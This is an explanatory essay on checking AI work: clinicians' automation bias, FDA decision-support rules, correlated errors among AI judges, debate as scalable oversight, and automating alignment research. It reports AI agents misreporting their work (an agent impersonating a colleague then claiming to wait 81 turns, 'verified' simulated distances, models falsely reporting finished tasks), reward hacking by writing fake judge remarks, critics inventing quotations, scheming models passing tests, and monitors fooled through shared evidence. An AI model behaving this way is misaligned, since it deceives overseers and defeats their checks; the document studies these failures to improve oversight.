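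The source of the advice may matter in other circumstances. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used the same materials and found that physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from AI. All the advice in that study was correct. If it had been wrong, trusting it would presumably have done harm.

None of the other experiments compares AI with a colleague. Lyell's and Taib's show that when software is wrong, people can do worse than they would without it. Physicians in Qazi's trial scored 14 points lower with AI advice that contained planted errors than with good AI advice, but the same errors from a colleague might have lowered their scores as much.

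The proposal to match scrutiny to measured performance is also sensible, and the participants in some of these experiments arguably did this. Dratsch's radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and Lyell's students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate. Their trust was reasonable on that evidence, and it failed because the researchers then made the software much less accurate than the participants had reason to expect. A doctor who checked every suggestion from an excellent system as if it were a guess would waste time that her other patients need.

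But someone has to measure how well a model performs, and a doctor can't do that while treating individual patients. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge from any single false alarm how the model performed overall.

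Even a well-measured record gives only an average. If a system is right 97% of the time, a doctor knows she can usually trust it, but not which of its suggestions will be wrong. The comparison with colleagues also ignores scale. A colleague's mistaken belief misleads the few doctors who ask him, while the same mistake in software can mislead doctors in every hospital that uses it.

A doctor who tends to adopt the first diagnosis she sees isn't an independent check on its source, whether that source is software or another doctor. Gaube and colleagues observe that doctors usually ask colleagues for advice after looking at the case themselves, whereas software often gives its answer at the start. They suggest that offering AI advice only on request might help. Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's. Reading the case first should make the doctor a better check,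 but it saves less time because she does the whole reading herself.

The averages also hide large differences between people. In Gaube's study, 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice they received, and another 28% got both of those cases wrong. Years of experience didn't predict who would be misled. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of published studies, found that experts and people with more confidence in their own judgement were less likely to follow incorrect advice. A hospital can't assume that either finding applies to its own staff without testing them.

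### Advice that is hard to verify

People seem to defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports this pattern in its survey of research on AI and medical education. This makes sense, since a busy doctor has less reason to check the output if checking takes almost as long as doing the work herself.

When software draws a box around a spot on the screen during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at the spot and decide within seconds whether it is a growth or a fold in the bowel. But if a language model attributes a patient's tiredness to a rare hormone disorder, checking that diagnosis requires the doctor to go back through the symptoms and test results, consider the alternatives and perhaps order more tests, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis herself.

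Sánchez suggests that this difference could explain why AI has helped doctors more with some tasks than with others. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths during colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without the software. In another trial, access to GPT-4 didn't measurably improve physicians' diagnoses of complex written cases. Sánchez presents the explanation as a hypothesis because neither trial tested it and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

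The hypothesis also fits the different effects that flags and their absence had in Taib's study. A false flag marks the exact spot to check, so the reader can quickly dismiss it. When the AI flags nothing, she has to search the whole image to be sure it missed nothing.

Lyell's results fit less well. Students could check an alert by opening the drug reference, yet they followed 64% of the false ones, so making a check easy doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The researchers also made some patients more complex than others. Simple patients came with six pieces of information, such as symptoms, allergies and requested medicines, and complex ones with 17. Neither this difference nor interrupting the students with another task significantly affected automation bias. Perhaps 17 pieces of information weren't enough to matter, or perhaps the reference made each alert about equally easy to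 check however complex the patient was.

Developers often have the software explain its advice so that doctors can check it more easily. Some explanations help. If a risk score adds two points for high blood pressure and one for age, a doctor can follow the sum and see if it used the wrong age. But a language model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. Greengrass (2026) argues in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that somebody has to check that account too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

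Explanations would be more useful if they gave the doctor something to check against the patient or the literature. For example, if the program showed which guideline it applied and which test result was missing, she could notice that the guideline is for adults and her patient is nine.

### The American rule on reviewable software

American law leaves some medical software unregulated only if review is possible. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, many of which need its clearance or approval before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in its full transcript of the FDA document.

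1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

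The mammogram software in the experiments fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how easily a radiologist can review it. But the FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among its examples of software that can fall outside device regulation, so Lyell's experiment is closer to the cases where the fourth criterion matters.

To meet that criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how they built and tested it, and how its reasoning applies to the particular patient. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data. One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that uses the radiologist's written findings and the patient's records to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the criterion because it doesn't properly disclose which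 information it uses or which factors most influenced a recommendation, even though doctors have enough time to consider its suggestions.

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. In one change, the FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option, if that option is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria. The 2022 version had in practice led developers to list several options even where only one made sense. Covington, a law firm, points out that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide when only one option is appropriate, or how AI products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could satisfy the criteria.

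The FDA treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions more strictly. It holds that such software can't meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor probably won't have time to review the basis of its advice. An alarm for a stroke or sepsis therefore counts as a device. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack from a few standard measurements may be exempt, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours isn't.

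This policy was already in the 2022 guidance, which placed it under the third criterion, although critics complained that the statute doesn't mention urgency there. The January 2026 revision moved it to the fourth criterion, where it fits better. The discussion of automation bias moved there too, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. National Law Review spotted some wording that still tied urgency to the third criterion, and the version of 29 January deleted such references. Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed, and that developers still don't know exactly which decisions count as time-critical.

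### Being able to review and actually reviewing

A doctor needs time to review AI advice, as the FDA says, but having enough time and information doesn't guarantee that she will review it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people don't always review AI output effectively and consistently. The FDA's guidance discusses automation bias mainly as something that time pressure makes worse, and its only citation on the subject is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper.

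The experiments suggest that the bias can be strong even when there is no emergency. Lyell's students were explicitly told to check, and every alert linked to a respected drug reference, but most still followed the false alarms. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, other diagnostic resources and training in how to question AI. They could review the advice, but many evidently didn't review it well enough.

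One trial with real patients suggests the opposite. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. A computer classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, so the physicians don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. This is reassuring, and it is better evidence about ordinary practice than invented cases are. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the result doesn't show how many wrong suggestions the physicians would have caught.

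The fourth criterion is still useful because nobody can check advice whose basis is hidden, but meeting it doesn't establish that anyone checks. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information they receive. A more informative test would include wrong recommendations and count how many of them users reject.

Hospitals could do the same with their own doctors, on simulated cases so that no patient is at risk, and use the results to decide what to delegate. In the example of the company that loses $50,000 per mistake, a check had to catch at least 40% of mistakes to justify using the agent. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, at 46%, would just meet that threshold, while Lyell's students, at 22%, would fall short. Both experiments were artificial, so a hospital shouldn't assume either figure applies to its own doctors, but they show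 that the decision to delegate can depend heavily on a catch rate that few hospitals are likely to know.

Existing hospital records are a poor substitute for tests with planted errors. Sánchez proposes studying how often doctors override the software, but warns that the rate is hard to interpret. If a doctor accepts 99% of its recommendations, the software may be excellent, or she may not be reading them. Planted errors can show which, because a doctor who doesn't read the recommendations will accept the wrong ones too.

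A hospital would also need to repeat the test, because doctors who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show a lasting loss of skill. But if the decline is real, a doctor may become a weaker check within a few months of the software's introduction, and her record of accepted recommendations would not show it.

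## AI systems as a check on other AI systems

A second AI system could check the work in place of a doctor or a programmer. It costs little, works fast and can read every case, so if it caught enough mistakes, people could delegate many tasks they now have to reserve for humans. Sumner already relied on this when he had copies of Claude review one another's code for the Bun port. But the second system may overlook the same mistakes the first one makes.

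### Why independence matters

Suppose two AI checkers each catch 80% of an agent's mistakes. If they fail independently, the second catches 80% of what the first misses, so only 4% of mistakes get past both and together they catch 96%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 80%. In general:

share that gets past both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

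As Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the value of a second check therefore depends on how it does on the first one's misses, and its overall accuracy can be misleading. In the earlier example, where the agent errs in 4% of cases and a mistake costs $50,000, one 80% check leaves an expected loss of $400 per case. What a second one is worth varies a lot:

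| How the two checkers fail | Mistakes they catch together | Remaining loss per case | Value of the second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 96% | $80 | $320 |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 90% | $200 | $200 |
| On the same cases | 80% | $400 | $0 |

The same reasoning applies to an agent and its only checker. According to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), an AI checker can be excellent at finding random errors but poor at finding the errors made by the model it checks.

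### How often models make the same mistake

Asking the same model again is the easiest way to get a second opinion, but it is worth little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels of copies of one Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the copies always err together. Panels of MiniMax models had a lower correlation, about 0.7.

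Models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, but more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. When a model graded the others, it also marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same answers itself.

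Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses, on cases with a trusted answer. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each model is wrong 8% of the time, two independent models would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases, while two of these models would both be wrong in about 5%. If one of them did the work and another checked it, the checker would miss about 60% of the mistakes.

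Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

For the three leading models, the average correlation was 0.56, which makes them worth 1.4 independent judges. This effective number of judges measures how much separate evidence a panel provides, but it doesn't predict how often the panel's vote will be right. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models seldom made the same mistakes. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

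A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

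*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges may make a wrong answer more likely to pass. Suppose a wrong answer is so plausible that each judge has a 60% chance of accepting it. A majority of three will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73% of the time.

The worst case is a mistake that every judge makes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Some of those 51 may be faults in the answer key, but where they are real mistakes, the judges' agreement hides them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a model that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. Looking for such contradictions can therefore reveal mistakes without an answer key, but it won't find a model that is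 consistently wrong.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), however, three leading models judged agents' work against lists of requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This was partly because some models were stricter than others. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory. A second model may be a much more useful check on work like this than on the preference questions that Hossain and colleagues used, so a company has to measure the overlap on its own task.

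### Evidence that the worker ignored

An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues use this case to show how an early mistake can shape a whole run. A checker that read only the agent's reports would probably conclude that Alex was slow to answer, while one that looked at the user list could have spotted the renamed account.

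A November 2026 study used Claude to read the complete logs of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the log before the run failed. The agents did nothing about it in 88% of these cases. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify the distances to some gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

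This is why a checker who sees only the worker's information adds little. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. They also cite Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), in which AI monitors approved or blocked payments, and every reliable way of fooling them went through a source of evidence that they shared. A rule that counted independent sources was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, but it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%.

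The 74% figure is probably too optimistic. Nobody reran the tasks with such a judge, and Claude knew that every run it read had failed, whereas a checker in ordinary use would not know that. The agents had ignored evidence that was often readily available to them, and another agent might do the same. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in less than a third of the 2,518 runs in a collection that Wang and colleagues cite. The study also covers only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered.

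Something flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the problem returned in another form. A company that adds an AI checker should let it look things up for itself, and should stop work when it objects until someone has dealt with the cause.

### How debate works

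Looking things up doesn't help when the answer isn't recorded anywhere. For such cases, researchers have proposed several methods of scalable oversight, which means helping people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. The best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, and a judge who knows less than either decides who wins.

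*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. Suppose an AI has changed a program, and the change is too large for the human judge to follow. A second AI reviews it and claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first AI responds by working through the function step by step. The second AI picks out a single step, which uses a library of existing code, and claims that the library doesn't behave as the first AI assumes. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up which version is in use, without having to understand the whole change.

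In training, each side gains what the other loses. Irving and colleagues hope this will reward honesty, because they assume that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI says how many primes there are below 1,048,576 and divides that total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opposing AI points to that half. The first AI then splits that half the same way. After 20 splits, they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test, whereas a judge working alone would have to test about a million.

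Debate works for a very large class of problems, at least if the debaters are perfect. A judge with limited computing time can directly check the answers to problems in NP, but debate extends this to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a calculation that takes a circuit of a million logic gates, it would be enough for the judge to read about 23 bits of the debate.

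These proofs assume that the judge never makes a mistake about the final, narrow claim. A real judge has to get that claim right without being swayed by confident writing, and she needs evidence that the debaters can't fake, such as the library version in the example. If two AIs debate whether a new model is safe to release, they may end up disagreeing about whether a test was realistic enough. The judge then has nothing to look up, and the debate has narrowed the question without settling it.

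### Breaking a question into easier ones

Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones and doesn't need an opponent. To judge the same code change, someone could ask whether the program still rejects wrong passwords, which other parts of it use the altered function, and what happens if the connection fails halfway through. Weaker AI systems or people answer these questions, and a human combines the answers. Iterated amplification, proposed in 2018, uses this process to train a stronger AI, which then helps with harder questions.

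*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) explains that iterated amplification depends on people being able to split a complex task safely into problems that weak AIs can solve. This demands a lot of the person splitting the task. If she is reviewing a change and forgets to ask whether it exposes private records, correct answers to her other questions won't reveal that it does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) adds that some tasks don't divide cleanly and that the pieces can lose important context.

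Small chances of error also add up. If a conclusion depends on 69 answers, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 50%. People can reduce this risk by checking the important answers twice, though an AI checker may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks.

### What the debate experiments found

The first test of debate, in 2018, used images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier that saw only six pixels of an image identified 59.4% of the digits correctly, and 88.9% when two competing programs chose which pixels to reveal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people answered questions about a story they couldn't read in full. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two humans who had read it, and 74% after hearing from one human adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debates between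 AIs brought no such benefit (78% after a debate, 80% after one AI adviser), partly because the AIs of the time were bad at finding useful quotations.

In both experiments, the debaters could reveal information the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't significantly outperform asking the judge without a debate, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's overview of the field.

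Results with stronger models are better, but they depend heavily on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with its solution, and a weaker AI judge decide whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over using the solver alone. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges checked much less after the critic responded, and treated its objection as one more opinion.

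Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this would be easy to test before relying on a critic. A single critique also gave almost all of the benefit, so a company may not need to pay for long debates. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by the same researchers that adds maths problems, concludes that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain ability level.

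Debate may be more valuable in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Within the first third of training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When debate added a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

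Two percentage points is a small gain. The more important result is that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. When it could write as much as it liked, it won almost every debate by being long-winded, so the researchers limited how much it could write. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues needed the answer key to measure all this, and they regard tasks without one as the most important open question.

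*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of human judges. Its 507 participants chose between two statements about obscure scientific and technological subjects. The researchers first gave about half of them a false belief about the subject. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also gave debates to various AI judges, without planting beliefs in the runs shown here.

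| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are too large to be due to chance. People who heard from a single AI adviser didn't improve, so the opposing argument seems to have caused the improvement. When several people read the same debate and their votes were weighted by confidence, the group was right 65.3% of the time. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three.

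This is encouraging for debate as a way of correcting people, but 57.6% is only a little better than chance, so a company couldn't use such a judge as its only check. The AI judges in the table started out far more accurate, presumably because they already knew many of the facts. That advantage would disappear on a question whose answer nobody knows.

### Arguments too tangled to expose

Debate also has a weakness that better judges wouldn't remove. Suppose the AI that wrote a code change defends it with a 200-step argument. The reviewer may have good reason to believe that one step is false but be unable to find it, and the AI that wrote the code may be unable to find it either. The usual rules require the reviewer to name the faulty step, so it loses the debate and the judge approves bad code. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such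 arguments appeared unprompted in earlier experiments.

One answer is to make the author write out a complete justification that a human could check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that for a hard problem this may be far too long for even an AI to produce. In prover-estimator debate, the repair that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the author, or prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The reviewer, or estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, instead of finding the false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator can give every smaller claim a low probability, and the prover can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable. The prover then loses, so it gains nothing by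 making an argument impossible to follow.

However, the method rejects some true arguments. If a conclusion needs fifty independent steps and the estimator gives each a 98% chance of being true, the conclusion gets only a 36% chance. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that still holds when these probabilities change slightly, such as a set of overlapping tests where no single one is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with such an argument wins. They also prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, without needing much more computing power. When deciding whether to release dangerous software, it is usually better to reject a good argument than to accept a bad one.

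So far this is mostly theory. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles, and the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

### When an AI checker is enough

An AI checker justifies releasing a task to an AI agent if someone has measured the share of the agent's actual mistakes that the checker catches, and that share is high enough for the stakes. In the example with a 4% error rate, a check had to catch at least 40% of mistakes before the company should delegate. If one leading model checked another and they shared errors as often as the models in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the checker would catch roughly 40%. The decision could then go either way, though it would seem easy to someone who looked only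 at the checker's 92% accuracy.

To measure the catch rate, the company needs a sample of the agent's work that experts have already judged and that contains some mistakes. It should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the agent, because *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. An upgraded agent may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the checker may miss a larger share of them.

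If experts can't tell which answers are right, a company can measure how often two AI systems agree but not how often both are wrong. Catalini and colleagues argue that this is why using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. Their claim is too broad for tasks where someone can measure what share of errors the checking system catches, but it is fair for other tasks.

Disagreement between AI systems is still useful, because it means at least one of them is wrong. If two models are each wrong in 8% of cases and both wrong in 5%, a person who settles every disagreement has to read only about 6% of the cases. If she always decides correctly, the error rate falls from 8% to 5%. If the models erred independently, she would read about 15% and the error rate would fall below 1%. The remaining mistakes are all in cases where the models agreed, so she never sees them.

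The same problem arises when AI critics read a company's case for releasing a new model. If five critics find no flaw, the company can be somewhat more confident, but all five may have missed the same flaw, just as several pieces of evidence about the model's safety may share an error. Unless someone has measured how often such critics miss a serious flaw, a human should still decide whether to release the model.

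## AI safety research, where results cannot be fully tested

Before a company releases a new model, its researchers try to establish whether the model is safe. Many AI companies plan to have agents do more and more of that work. This work is part of alignment research, in which researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend and to find out whether they do.

AI companies have a good reason to use agents for safety research. Agents already speed up the work of making models more capable, while human safety researchers are scarce and slow and may run out of time without help. But an agent that does this research also produces the evidence for releasing its own successor.

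### Why nobody can just try it

Developers test whether a new model is better at maths by giving it problems with known answers. They have no such answers to check its safety against, because the decisive test could itself cause the harm they want to prevent.

A model that behaves well in harmless tests may still be unsafe. It may be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and a scheming model has a strong reason to behave well during a test.

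Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. They give a model an incentive to lie and count how often it does, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or deliberately build a flawed model to see whether their methods expose the flaw. Someone then has to judge what the results mean for the system in use.

### The Security Institute's argument

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that automating AI safety research could leave a company confident that a dangerous system is safe. They consider a plan in which people and each generation of agents study the next generation and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company releases the new agents, which then help study their successors.

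They assume that the research agents aren't scheming and don't sabotage the work. They also set aside the possibility that the research finds no solution, because the company would then at least know it had failed.

1. The company needs an estimate that is accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Making the estimate involves hard-to-supervise tasks, on which people's judgement is systematically flawed.
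3. Agents that learn from this judgement will make mistakes that reviewers miss, and these are likely to be harder to spot than human researchers' mistakes.
4. Nobody can safely correct such mistakes by trial and error, because a single wrong estimate could release a dangerous system.
5. The agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to.

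Inferring safety from stand-in measures is one of the hard tasks. Suppose a model tells the truth in 99% of honesty tests. It may be honest, or it may have learned to recognize honesty tests, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't show which.

The fourth premise sets this research apart from most science. The physicists who believed in the aether hurt nobody before later experiments corrected them.

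### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

The other hard task is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine agents writing ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the "persona selection model", a theory that training mostly selects one humanlike character from the many that a model has learned to imitate. Each paper may be sound given that assumption, but the conclusion drawn from all ten can still be far too confident.

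An example with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming. Each of the ten papers reports one test, which a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. The new agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so, and the probability that the new agent is scheming falls to about 0.02%, or 1 in 4,100.

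Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming agent passes every test. The chance that a scheming agent passes all ten is then:

(90% × 1/1,024) + (10% × 1) ≈ 10.1%

The probability that the agent is scheming becomes:

(20% × 10.1%) ÷ (20% × 10.1% + 80% × 100%) ≈ 2.5%

That is about 1 in 41, so a company that overlooked the shared assumption would think its agent a hundred times safer than the evidence supports. Even a small doubt about the theory matters:

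| Chance that the theory is wrong | Chance that the agent is scheming after ten passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 11% |

If there is a 10% chance that a theory is wrong, a hundred more papers based on it would leave the risk at about 2.4%. A single equally strong test that didn't depend on the theory would halve that risk. Agents that produce research easily may therefore add very little safety evidence unless someone ensures that the papers rest on different assumptions.

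In practice nobody knows the 10%, and the company may not have noticed what the papers share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. Reading only a few key papers makes the calculation easier, but then the company has to trust whoever chose them, and that may be an agent.

### Mistakes that survive review

When developers train an agent on human approval, they remove the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 74. If training removes mistakes in the same proportions, 8 obvious and 18 subtle mistakes remain, and reviewers catch only 9 of these 26.

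The agent has improved, since 17 mistakes now get past the reviewers instead of 26. But the reviewers see the number of mistakes they catch fall from 74 to 9, and may conclude that the agent is nearly perfect. Their catch rate has also fallen, from 74% to 35%, so a clean review is weaker evidence that the work is correct than it was before.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect trouble. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents built from the same model will tend to share errors, and they can write more papers than anyone has time to read. Eventually they may use arguments that people can't follow.

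They support this premise more with reasoning than with measurements. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. Those figures, from April 2026, show that models sometimes misreport their work, but this kind of cheating is fairly easy to catch. They don't show that AI mistakes in safety research are harder to find than human ones. The rest of the argument is still persuasive without that comparison, because a human team would also have to judge stand-in measures and combine related evidence.

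### Why oversight methods may not be enough

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate and other existing scalable oversight methods can produce a reliable safety estimate. One reason is that these methods split a question into smaller ones, some of which require the same difficult judgement. For example, experts may still disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a new agent. Splitting a question helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody has established how often that is true in alignment research.

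Combining the pieces is also a problem. In a debate about a logical argument, one false step is enough to defeat the conclusion, but the ten papers may contain none. A debate that narrowed to one calculation in one paper would find nothing wrong, because the mistake is treating the papers as independent.

The alternative is to train agents on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then be asked to design a new one. But if people can't tell a good honesty test from a bad one, they can't tell whether the training worked.

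The Institute's researchers see some hope of solving these problems. They suggest asking non-experts to use an agent to reproduce finished research that the agent has never seen and whose correct result experts already know. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers to see how many a second team finds.

### Carlsmith's order of work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay he wrote in April 2025, before he joined Anthropic. He thinks people can automate the research they can test, then use it to improve their judgement of the rest.

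He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people test a hypothesis by experiment or check a proof by formal methods. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it wouldn't count because physicists could test its predictions.

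Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith expects people to judge it about as well as they judge biology or physics. Experiments on AI models also run quickly, and researchers can look inside a model far more easily than inside a brain. He would automate experimental research first and use much of it to test ways of supervising conceptual work.

Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which oversight methods help people find them. If a method keeps working as the questions get harder, that is some evidence that it will work on questions nobody can yet answer.

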